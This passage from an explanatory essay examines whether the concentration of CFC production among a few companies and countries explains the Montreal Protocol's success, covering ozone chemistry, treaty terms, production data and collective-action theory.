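# Concentrated CFC production and the success of the Montreal Protocol

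## CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty in which governments agreed to limit, and later to end, the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the 1980s a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and people who write about the treaty often give this as a reason why it worked. The explanation combines three claims: that governments could reach a deal because only a few companies had to comply, that officials could monitor production because there were only a few factories to track, and that governments could enforce the deal because they knew which companies to stop. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A handful of companies might be easy to monitor but very hard to persuade, and a deal that was easy to reach in 1987 could have become hard to enforce by 2010, once other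 countries had factories of their own.

### What CFCs are and how they destroy ozone

A CFC molecule consists of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them attractive replacements for the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in early refrigerators. By the 1980s they were common in ordinary households. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012), a short history by the UN Environment Programme, lists uses including air conditioners, refrigerators, hair spray, mattress foam, water-heater insulation and the safety foam in car dashboards. Dry cleaners and makers of electronic parts used CFCs and related chemicals as solvents. Making and selling all these chemicals, and the goods that relied on them, involved hundreds of thousands of employees and billions of dollars of capital, so the few producers supplied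 a great many industries.

The stability that made CFCs useful also makes them destructive. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift for years until they reach the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 16 kilometres up and holds most of the planet's ozone. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule, and it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. In the stratosphere that same ultraviolet light is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and free a chlorine atom. The simplest version of what happens next has two steps:

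Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who worked this out, estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules.

Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica because of the weather there. Each winter and spring, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex encircles the continent and traps very cold air, in which thin clouds form at high altitude. These clouds amplify the ozone destruction, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The result is the ozone hole, a severe seasonal thinning of the ozone layer. Where CFCs are released makes no practical difference, because they last long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere.

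### From hypothesis to treaty

Molina and Rowland, then at the University of California, Irvine, published their hypothesis in *Nature* in June 1974. Several countries banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols later in the decade, before anyone had proved the theory, but world use kept growing.

In March 1985 a group of countries that included most of the large CFC producers signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It provided for research and further talks but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported abnormally low ozone above their station at Halley Bay. This was the first real evidence that the ozone layer was thinning, though, as UNEP points out, nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible. Negotiators went ahead anyway. They got some help in 1986, when DuPont, which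 made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the main American industry lobby switched to supporting global limits.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It took effect on 1 January 1989, after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986.

The protocol signed in 1987 was modest. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to fight fires, and required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs but only a freeze on halons. It also included an "adjustment" procedure that lets the parties speed up the cuts for a listed chemical by a decision at one of their meetings, without waiting years for every parliament to ratify. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. The parties soon used both procedures. In London in 1990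 they agreed to end CFC production altogether, by 2000 in developed countries, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Developed countries were also to stop producing halons by 1994, though negotiators in 1987 had thought them too important to cut at all.

UNEP judges that the 1987 provisions alone would have left the ozone layer in grave danger. Any explanation of the treaty's success therefore has to cover both why governments signed in Montreal and why they agreed within five years to ban CFCs rather than halve them.

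### What the treaty limits

The obligations fall on governments, and each government decides for itself how to meet them, whether by quotas, taxes, bans on particular uses or something else. What it has to do is keep two national totals under a ceiling. One is production. The other is consumption, which the treaty defines in an unusual way:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country's factories make 100 tonnes of CFCs in a year, and its traders import 10 tonnes and export 40. Its consumption is 70 tonnes, even if half of that is still unsold at the end of the year. Officials can calculate this figure from the records of producers, importers and exporters, without tracking how many people sprayed a can or recharged an air conditioner. Each government reports its data every year.

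The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption. A limit on production alone would have placed no direct duty on countries without factories, while a limit on consumption alone would have left producing countries free to expand for export. Worldwide, the two totals are the same, apart from errors in the records, because one country's export is another's import. Both are measured in weighted tonnes, so a chemical that destroys more ozone per tonne counts for more. The treaty's measure of production excludes amounts that a country destroys by approved methods. It also excludes feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory uses up in making other chemicals, on the reasoning that little or none of a substance consumed on site reaches the air.

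Developing countries got a slower timetable under Article 5 of the Protocol. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per head each year. After the revisions of the early 1990s the limits on the main CFCs, for production and consumption alike, looked like this:

| Limit on CFCs | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989, at the 1986 level | 1999, at the 1995–97 average |
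| 50% cut | no separate step | 2005 |
| 75% cut | 1994 | no separate step |
| 85% cut | no separate step | 2007 |
| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

A few "essential uses" survived the final dates for a time, asthma inhalers being the best-known case.

### Why a country might have stayed out

Ozone protection is a collective good, a benefit that reaches every member of a group whether or not that member helped pay for it. If other countries give up CFCs, a country that keeps using them still benefits from the ozone layer's recovery. This tempts countries to free ride by leaving the cost to others.

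A made-up example shows how strong the temptation to leave CFC cuts to other countries can be. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and cutting a tonne of CFCs costs the country that makes the cut $4 and saves each of the ten, itself included, $1 of harm. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays $4 and gains $10, which leaves it $6 better off. But a country that cuts alone pays $4 to gain $1, and if the other nine are already cutting, it can gain $9 without paying anything. Whatever the others do, it is $3 better off not cutting. More generally, with *n* identical countries, a benefit *b* to each and a cost *c* to the one that cuts, the group gains from a cut whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, while a country acting alone gains only if *b* is greater than *c*. Real countries are not identical, and one with enough at stake might cut whatever the rest did.

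Producers face a similar problem. If one company stops selling CFCs, its rivals can fill its orders, so the company loses customers and the ozone layer benefits little.

The Protocol discourages free riding partly by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. Article 4 barred parties from importing controlled substances from those countries, along with some products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption, so any CFCs it sold to them counted as its own consumption. The London amendment banned such exports outright. A country that bought its CFCs abroad would therefore lose its suppliers if it stayed out, and could keep using the chemicals for a while only by joining and accepting a schedule for giving them up. According to UNEP, the parties have never had to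 enforce these sanctions specifically and nobody has challenged them, yet they "undoubtedly contributed" to universal membership. That seems likely, but there is little evidence of how much they contributed, because the parties never had to carry out the threat.

The parties also used money as an inducement. In 1990 they set up the Multilateral Fund to help Article 5 countries pay for switching to substitutes. Developed countries pay into the Fund, and an executive committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from Article 5 countries decides how to spend it. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, most of the practical work goes through UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank. By 2012 the Protocol and its Fund had supported more than 6,000 projects worth over $2.5 billion. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the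 parties, meeting in Kigali in November 2026, agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest carries over from earlier years. In the ten-country example, the Fund lowers *c* for the countries least able to pay it, and the trade rules penalize countries that stay out.

### What counts as success

Success here means that countries joined, production fell, and the ozone layer is on course to recover. All three could be due to factors other than the number of producers, such as cheap substitutes, the trade rules, or public alarm about skin cancer. The record that follows describes these outcomes but does not by itself favour one explanation.

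The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union) and was the first treaty in United Nations history to achieve universal ratification.

Production has fallen almost as far. According to UNEP, consumption of all ozone-depleting substances had fallen by about 98 per cent by 2011. In November 2026, Meg Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, said 99.5 per cent of these substances had been phased out. Such official totals are based on government reports. They exclude feedstock and did not include the CFC-11 that some factories made illegally in the 2010s.

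The ozone layer responds slowly because CFCs survive in the atmosphere for decades and, as NASA notes, still leak from old building insulation and landfills. Every four years, UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion. According to the 2022 edition, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 over the rest of the world if current policies stay in place. The executive summary of the next edition is available in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

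The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the treaty's effect. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak loss of ozone more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere. NOAA's scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expect recovery later this century. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000. His estimate is a better measure of the treaty's effect than the hole's raw size because it holds the weather fixed.

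The feedstock exemption raises a more serious doubt about the dates. Earlier projections assumed that about 0.5 per cent of feedstock production escapes. Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the typical figure at 3.6 per cent, and feedstock use has been rising while other uses have shrunk. If leakage continues at that rate, they calculate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years late, with a range of six to eleven. MIT's account of the same research puts recovery in 2073 instead of 2066, or in 2065 with no leakage. Because 2066 is itself much later than the official date of 2040 for most of the world, the length of the delay is safer to rely on than either end date.

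## How concentrated CFC production was

In 1981 about nineteen companies, with plants in sixteen countries, made most of the world's CFCs. A handful of these companies were far larger than the rest. By 1986 the United States and the European Community accounted for more than two thirds of world output.

### Companies

The best list of producers is in *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body. It covers the two most common CFCs. CFC-11 went mainly into foam and aerosol cans, and CFC-12 into refrigeration and aerosol cans. The list has 20 names, but one, Union Carbide, had stopped making CFCs in 1977. Of the other 19, five were American, four Japanese, two French, two West German, two British, and one each Dutch, Italian, Canadian and Australian. Counting the Canadian company, Du Pont Canada, as part of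 DuPont leaves 18.

These companies reported their own output, and the association's accountants added estimates for producers that did not report:

| Output in 1981, million pounds | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 632.6 | 774.5 | 1,407.1 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe (estimate) | 50.6 | 213.5 | 264.1 |
| India (estimate) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Total | 683.7 | 990.4 | 1,674.1 |
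| Reporting companies' share | 93% | 78% | 84% |

The total is about 759,000 tonnes. The reporting companies' 84 per cent share is uncertain because the Soviet figures are largely guesswork. The Soviet Union published its output only for 1968 to 1975, when it grew by 18 per cent a year. The accountants assumed that growth continued at that rate, which makes Soviet output in 1981 2.7 times the 1975 figure. They also assumed that Eastern Europe made 15 per cent as much as the Soviet Union, and that China made nothing. If Soviet and East European output had instead stayed at its 1975 level, the reporting companies' share would be 93 per cent.

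Later data suggest that the 18 per cent growth did not last. Five more years at that rate would have raised Soviet output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 to nearly 240,000 tonnes in 1986. But according to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991), the Soviet Union reported using about 122,000 tonnes of all five CFCs then under control (a 1990 figure that UNEP used for 1986), and Eastern Europe as a whole exported very little. If growth slowed or stopped before 1981, the companies' true share was above 84 per cent.

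The assumption about China probably has a small effect in the opposite direction. UNEP estimated that all the countries still outside the treaty in 1991, including China and India, accounted for 7 per cent of world consumption of CFCs and halons in 1986. Its estimate of total consumption was about 23,000 tonnes, or 2 per cent, higher than the production governments had reported. If those estimates are roughly right, no very large producers were missing from the record.

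### Plants and countries

Plants outnumbered companies because many companies owned subsidiaries abroad. The Chemical Manufacturers Association names fourteen subsidiaries and joint ventures. DuPont, for example, had them in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and the French company Ugine Kuhlmann had them in Australia, Spain and Venezuela. If each of the nineteen companies and fourteen subsidiaries ran at least one plant, there were at least 33 plants, not counting those in India and the Soviet bloc.

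The plants in Western Europe are the best documented. In a 1978 study for the European Commission, *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*, Kendall, Bevington and Crayston found that ten companies had eleven plants in five Community countries. About 2,100 people worked in CFC manufacture there, while the aerosol industry, the largest customer, employed about 43,000.

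By 1986 at least nineteen countries that later joined the treaty were making CFCs or halons. Seven were members of the European Community: France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The other twelve were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela. India also had producers.

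Output figures for single countries are hard to find, partly because production was so concentrated. When an MP asked in 1988 how much the United Kingdom produced, the minister replied that nobody gave separate figures for any member state (Hansard, 1988). Kendall and colleagues had met the same problem ten years earlier. No country in the Community had more than two companies that both made and sold CFCs, so each company could have worked out its rival's output by subtracting its own from the national total.

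Production in the main blocs in 1986 can still be pieced together from several sources. The European figures below come from the industry's own federation, as reported in Hansard, and leave out CFC-115, a minor product. The American figure is the sum of the company figures discussed below, and the other figures come from UNEP.

| CFCs in 1986, thousand tonnes | Production | Use |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | 438 | 307 |
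| United States | 329 | 323 |
| Japan | no separate figure | 131 |
| Soviet Union | no separate figure | 122 |
| All countries in the treaty by 1991 | 1,115 | 1,044 |

The Community made about 39 per cent of the total and the United States 29 per cent. Japan and the Soviet Union were in regions with little external trade in CFCs, so they probably made about as much as they used. If so, these three countries and the Community together made roughly nine tenths of the world's CFCs.

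European companies sold about 30 per cent of their output outside the Community, while American production and use were almost equal. A cap on production therefore threatened European companies' exports as well as their sales at home.

UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, prepared for a 1986 workshop, puts the American share at over 70 per cent in the early 1960s and 34 per cent in 1984, and attributes the fall to the American ban on CFCs in most aerosols. Production was spreading across countries, but mostly within the same group of companies. The industry survey included 20 companies in 1977 and 21 in 1984.

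### The largest companies

Maxwell and Briscoe's study of DuPont's strategy, *There's Money in the Air* (1997), describes an industry with "fewer than half a dozen major producers". It puts DuPont's share of capacity in the mid-1970s at more than half in the United States and nearly a quarter worldwide.

For the United States it is possible to check this company by company. The treaty measures its cuts against output in 1986, so in December 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed to know what that output had been. In EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), it gave every company that had made, imported or exported the chemicals in 1986 thirty days to report the amounts. It then issued production allowances based on the answers. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) prints the allowances for each company and chemical, and adding up the five main CFCs by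 weight gives these shares:

| Holder of the allowance | Output in 1986, thousand tonnes | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 165.6 | 50.4% | 0.254 |
| Allied-Signal | 82.1 | 25.0% | 0.062 |
| Elf Atochem | 52.9 | 16.1% | 0.026 |
| LaRoche | 28.2 | 8.6% | 0.007 |
| Total | 328.8 | 100% | 0.349 |

The total in the last column is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration calculated by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to 0. Squaring gives extra weight to large companies, so a market of four companies scores higher if one is dominant than if all four are equal, which gives 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. For American CFCs that number is 2.9, so the market was about as concentrated as one with three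 equal producers.

The companies named are those that held the allowances in 1992. Neither Elf Atochem nor LaRoche appears in the 1981 survey, which lists five active American producers rather than four. If one of the four allowances combines the output of two earlier companies, the actual index for 1986 was a little lower. For instance, splitting Elf Atochem's share equally between two companies would reduce the index from 0.35 to 0.34.

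Concentration also varied by chemical. The index was 0.28 for CFC-11 and 0.31 for CFC-12, which all four companies made. Only DuPont and Allied-Signal made CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronic parts, and its index was 0.60. By 1986, CFC-113 made up about a fifth of reported world CFC output by weight, but the industry's 1981 survey leaves it out.

European CFC production was less concentrated. Kendall and colleagues estimated each company's capacity in thousands of tonnes a year: 100 for Hoechst (including a smaller company whose output it sold), 80 each for Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and Pechiney Ugine Kuhlmann, 60 for Montedison, 25 each for Rhône-Poulenc and Kali-Chemie, 20 each for Akzo and ISC Chemicals, and 12 for DuPont's Dutch plant. These estimates give a concentration index of 0.16, about the same as for six companies of equal size. Kendall and colleagues caution that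 the estimates are approximate, since a plant's capacity depends on the mix of CFCs it is making.

DuPont and Allied-Signal made 75 per cent of American CFCs in 1986. The four largest European companies had 76 per cent of the European Community's capacity in 1978. If they had the same share of its output in 1986, the six companies together made slightly over half of the world's CFCs that year, not counting their plants elsewhere. This estimate is rough because it mixes capacity with output and uses figures eight years apart. It suggests that Maxwell and Briscoe's phrase is reasonable if one stresses the word "major", although a deal among the six would have left out nearly half of world production.

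DuPont's share of world output in 1986 is less certain than its share of American output. It is usually put at about a quarter. DuPont's American plants made 15 per cent of the reported world total, so to reach a quarter its plants abroad would have had to make about another 113,000 tonnes, which is a lot for subsidiaries the size of its Dutch one. The one-quarter figure may include joint ventures, or it may date from the 1970s, when the American market was a larger share of the world market.

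### Why so few companies made CFCs

CFCs are safe to handle, but the chemicals that go into them are not. To make CFC-11 and CFC-12, a factory reacts carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic and corrosive, in the presence of a catalyst. Each step replaces one chlorine atom with a fluorine atom:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F (CFC-11) + HCl

CCl₃F + HF → CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) + HCl

Both reactions happen in the same vessel. Operators can adjust the conditions to change the proportions of the two products, but they cannot make only one, so a producer needs customers for both.

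CFC production also needs other chemical plants. According to Kendall and colleagues, making 1,000 tonnes of an equal mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 required about 1,200 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 240 to 250 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride. The hydrogen fluoride was made from sulphuric acid and the mineral fluorspar, and making the carbon tetrachloride required large amounts of chlorine and electricity. The whole chain also produced more than 1,000 tonnes of hydrochloric acid, which the producer had to sell or use. A company that already made chlorine and acids therefore had an advantage. Seven of the Community's ten producers were among the world's twenty largest chemical companies.

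Large plants were cheaper to run per tonne. Most CFC-11 and CFC-12 came from units that ran continuously except during maintenance and breakdowns. Kendall and colleagues doubted that such units could run stably at less than half their capacity, and even if they could, the fixed costs would be spread over fewer tonnes. A producer therefore needed large, steady sales. Some small producers were better off making the more expensive CFCs in batches and buying CFC-11 and CFC-12 from a larger rival. Maxwell and Briscoe also say that DuPont's scale gave it a substantial advantage.

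CFCs were cheap for their weight, so shipping them added a lot to the price. Maxwell and Briscoe give this as the reason companies built plants near their large markets. Without that cost, economies of scale might have led to a few enormous plants supplying the whole world. Together, economies of scale and shipping costs explain quite well why most countries that made CFCs in the 1980s had only one or two producers, why the United States and Japan had more, and why the same corporate names appeared on several continents. Canada, Australia and Brazil each had two producers, according to UNEP's workshop papers. Companies could still export, as European sales abroad show, particularly when they had idle plant.

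Know-how probably mattered more for selling the old CFCs than for making them. Producers gave customers technical help and researched new uses, and Kendall and colleagues credit this work with much of the growth in demand. A new producer could copy the chemical reaction more easily than the incumbents' relationships with refrigerator makers and foam companies.

### How hard it was for a new producer to enter

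CFC-11 and CFC-12 were easier to make than a product like an advanced microchip. Companies had been selling CFC-12 since 1931, and by the 1970s both were bulk chemicals with thin profit margins. Small companies in poorer countries could make them. Two Indian and two Argentine producers appear in the records of the Chemical Manufacturers Association from 1968, when the four together made around 300 tonnes. Their combined output reached about 3,400 tonnes in 1976. The Soviet Union had a far larger industry outside the group of reporting companies, so producers did not need to belong to that group to make CFCs.

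New producers struggled to make a profit. Both Argentine companies gave up in 1979, and the two Indian ones together made only about 1,300 tonnes in 1981, when Hoechst alone had capacity for about 100,000 tonnes. Established producers had plenty of idle capacity they could use to undercut a newcomer. UNEP's workshop papers show that in 1984 the European Community made 322,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 with a declared capacity of 480,000, and that Canada and Australia were using about half of their capacity. In the United States, the loss of the aerosol market had left so much spare capacity that prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Some American plants closed. Newcomers in Europe also faced a legal obstacle, because from 1980 the Community required its members to prevent any increase in capacity for these two CFCs.

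The industry stayed concentrated in the early 1980s mainly because new companies had little reason to enter it. This protected existing producers less than a patent or a secret process would have, and the protection depended on local conditions. Even while factories in Europe and North America stood half idle, a new plant could make sense in a country where demand for refrigerators was growing quickly, imports were expensive and the government wanted a domestic supply, as was later the case in China and India.

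## The case that few producers made agreement easier

The European Community, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union produced roughly nine tenths of the world's CFCs in 1986. Many people think this made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate. Four parties can find out what each of the others needs, write it into a treaty and notice if one of them breaks the agreement. This would have been harder for a hundred parties with 1 per cent of production each.

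Writers on the treaty often argue that having few CFC producers made agreement easier. Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (*Governing the invisible commons*, 2014) note that earlier studies stress "a limited number of major industrial producers", along with scientific progress and the availability of substitutes. Falkner (*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*) contrasts the small group of large CFC producers with the industries that bought from them, which ranged from refrigerator repair shops to large electronics companies and were "too diverse to coordinate their activities". Houser and Libecap (*Public Choice Issues in International Collective Action*, 2017) draw a parallel with cartels, groups of sellers that agree to limit output. They write that bringing in the largest producers is "critical to the success of any production cartel".

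A broader version of the argument concerns transaction costs, the costs of reaching and enforcing an agreement. *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities* (Libecap 2013) lists four things that raise these costs: scientific uncertainty, differences in what the parties want, unequal information among them, and the fear that members will cheat or newcomers will enter. Libecap rates the transaction costs of the Montreal Protocol as medium. They were higher than for setting up a national park but lower than for limiting greenhouse gases or the catch of Atlantic bluefin tuna, partly because governments could see who was contributing to the problem. This argument is about countries more than companies, but having few producers should ease at least two of the four problems, though not the scientific uncertainty about whether CFCs destroy ozone. When about eighteen companies make most CFCs, it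 is easier to know who makes them and to notice cheating.

### Why small groups can cooperate

The underlying theory comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that if a collective good is worth more to one member of a group than its total cost, that member gains by paying for all of it, even if no one else contributes. Olson called a group with such a member privileged. Small groups are more likely to be privileged, because each member tends to get a larger share of a given total benefit when fewer members divide it.

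Even if no member would gain by providing the good alone, a few might gain by providing it together. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, examined this case in *Collective Action* (1982). The key quantity is *k*, the smallest number of members who would gain by providing the good even if all the others contributed nothing. A privileged group has a *k* of 1. In general, *k* is the number of members whose gains must be added up, starting with the largest, before the sum exceeds *C*.

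In this invented example, a good costs 40 and is worth 100 in total to the group. The table shows how *k* changes with the way the members share the benefit.

| Invented group | Gain to each member | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Five unequal members | 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 | 1 |
| Five equal members | 20 | 3 |
| Twenty equal members | 5 | 9 |

In the unequal group of five, the largest member pays the full cost of 40 and gains 45, for a net gain of 5. In the equal group of five, two members together gain exactly 40, which only covers the cost, so a third must join for them to gain overall. In the group of twenty equal members, eight acting together would only break even, so a ninth must join. If the nine split the cost equally, each pays about 4.4 for a benefit of 5, while the other eleven get the same benefit without paying.

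Inequality among members matters as much as their number. A group of twenty in which one member gains 45 also has a *k* of 1, however little the other nineteen gain. But large members tend to pay for everybody, which Olson described as the exploitation of the great by the small.

Bargaining adds another cost. A group of *n* parties contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 parties form 10 pairs and 20 parties form 190. Suppose each pair in the example must spend 0.2 to reach an understanding. Nine members would now pay 40 for the good and 7.2 for their 36 pairs, which is more than the 45 they gain. They would need a tenth member, so *k* would rise from 9 to 10. The member who gains 45 alone would have no bargaining cost.

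Counting pairs exaggerates the difficulty of large negotiations, because parties can form blocs. If the twelve members of the European Community had bargained separately with one another and with the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, there would have been 105 pairs. With the Community as a single party, there were six. The twelve still had to agree among themselves, but they had permanent institutions for doing so. Epstein and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the ozone talks, with countries that shared similar interests forming subgroups, which made a deal easier to reach.

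The political scientist Duncan Snidal applied this reasoning to states in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He argued that two or three large states could sustain international cooperation together, since each would know that the arrangement might collapse if it left. Many scholars at the time thought that cooperation needed one dominant country to pay for it. Snidal's version fits ozone best, because neither the United States nor the Community made even half of the world's CFCs.

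### Governments and companies as separate groups

"Few producers" can mean a few producing countries or a few companies. The two groups wanted different things, and the theory applies to them differently.

For governments, the collective good is an intact ozone layer, and the United States had a great deal to gain from it. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle 1989) reports EPA's estimate that uncontrolled CFCs would cause about 154 million additional cases of the less dangerous kinds of skin cancer in the United States by 2075. Halving CFC production and freezing halons would reduce that to 3.7 million. Houser and Libecap cite an estimate that controls on ozone-depleting substances would bring the United States over $3 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion. If American cuts alone had produced only a tenth of those benefits, they would still have been worth about fourteen times their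 cost. On these figures, the countries of the world were a privileged group, in which one member, the United States, was willing to pay for the collective good alone.

The size of the American stake depends on the country's population, how prone its people are to skin cancer and how much they would pay to avoid it, and has little to do with how many companies made CFCs. A country gains by cutting alone if its own benefit from each tonne cut exceeds the cost, whether it makes 1 per cent of the world's CFCs or 30 per cent. But a country that makes 1 per cent can prevent only 1 per cent of the damage. Concentrated production mattered because a few willing governments could deliver most of the benefit by themselves.

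If the largest producing countries had enough reason to cut CFCs anyway, the treaty may have changed less than it seems to have. According to Neumayer (2001), in *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation can...*, a 1997 statistical study by the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the Montreal Protocol reduced CFCs by little more than the major producers would have out of self-interest. They suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium". Libecap draws on the same work in describing the American phase-out as close to private provision of a public good.

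Neumayer raises two objections. The first is that countries may have cut CFCs early because they expected a treaty, in which case the negotiations deserve some credit for cuts that look voluntary. The second is that Murdoch and Sandler considered only the original Protocol, and governments would have been much less likely to make the deeper cuts of the 1990s without an agreement. The second objection seems stronger, since the 1987 treaty required only half of the cuts needed. Small-group theory therefore explains how governments agreed to a modest first step better than it explains how they came to ban CFCs.

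An intact ozone layer brings a chemical company no revenue, so no group of companies, however small, would gain commercially by paying to protect it. In this sense *k* does not exist for them. Companies can gain from two other collective goods. A common cap on output makes CFCs scarcer and raises their price, and uniform rules keep a company under strict limits at home from losing its customers to a rival abroad.

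In a concentrated industry, each producer gets a larger share of the gain from cutting output. When a company with half the market cuts its output, it collects about half of the extra revenue that the higher price brings on remaining sales, while a company with a twentieth of the market collects about a twentieth. Each company would still do better if the others cut and it did not. A treaty solves this problem because governments enforce the cap. Allowances based on 1986 output, such as those the EPA issued, also give each existing producer a fixed share and leave newcomers with nothing.

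Without that enforcement, having few producers may not be enough. Libecap describes how the main American oil-producing states tried to coordinate output from 1933 to 1972 through a joint commission, which recommended a yearly cap. All of them could see that they would benefit from higher prices, but Texas, by far the largest producer, would not cut more than its share to support the price, and no state would give the commission power over its industry. The arrangement remained loose and never earned as much as it could have.

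Being few made it easier for CFC companies to act together, but it did not guarantee that they would want a cap. They could just as easily unite against a treaty, as they did before 1986.

### The bargaining of 1986 and 1987

The small number of producers cannot explain why governments agreed when they did. When negotiators met in Vienna in March 1985, the Americans and Europeans could not agree on any controls, but two years later they did, although the industry was about as concentrated as before. Houser and Libecap attribute the change to new evidence, including the ozone hole, and to progress on substitutes. Concentration could still have helped by letting a few governments act quickly once they wanted to.

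Only a few governments' consent was indispensable. Output figures in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a study for the US Department of Energy, show that the European Community, the United States and Japan made 91 per cent of the two main CFCs produced by reporting companies in 1986. Fifty countries took part in the Montreal talks, but most had little or no production to give up.

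The main dispute was between the Community and the United States. The United States first proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The Community, where British and French companies were especially wary of regulation, wanted something closer to a cap at existing levels. The compromise was a freeze in 1989, a 20 per cent cut from 1993 and a 50 per cent cut from 1998.

This compromise was easier for Europe than it sounds. Aerosols accounted for 53 per cent of the Community's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, and spray-can makers already had cheap alternatives. After the treaty, McDonald reports, the Community negotiated a voluntary agreement with the aerosol industry to cut its use by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. That alone would reduce consumption of the two chemicals by about 47 per cent. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so it could not make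 the same easy cut. Europe's heavy use of CFCs in aerosols therefore contributed at least as much to the Community's agreement to a 50 per cent cut as its small number of producers did.

#### The threshold for entry into force

The Protocol could take effect only after eleven ratifications covering two thirds of world consumption. Neumayer explains how such a rule can discourage free riding. If the treaty cannot start without a particular country, that country cannot stay out and benefit from other countries' cuts. The rule also reassures countries that ratify early, because they have no obligations until enough others have joined.

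The rule works best when a few countries are large. In a world of a hundred equal countries, each could stay out and expect the treaty to go ahead. In 1986 the Community and the United States each used over a quarter of the world's CFCs. The countries that had joined by 1991 accounted for about 65 per cent of world consumption without the Community, and about 64 per cent without the United States, both just under the threshold. These estimates are rough because they count only CFCs and are not adjusted for how much ozone each chemical destroys. But they suggest that each of the two largest parties had something close to a veto, and so could not stay out and expect the treaty to go ahead. Japan and the Soviet Union had no such veto, because the others could have passed the threshold without either of them.

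Neumayer also points out that the threat of having no treaty at all is not entirely believable, because if too few countries ratify, those that have can lower the threshold and try again. And once the treaty is in force, the threshold does nothing to stop a member from breaking it. The threat of having no treaty was never tested, because the US Senate approved the Protocol unanimously in March 1988 and the Community gave its formal approval on 16 December, about two weeks before the treaty took effect.

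#### Clauses for particular parties

Because so few parties were essential, negotiators could deal with those parties' problems one at a time. Several clauses of the Protocol are worded to apply to any country, but each met the needs of a particular one.

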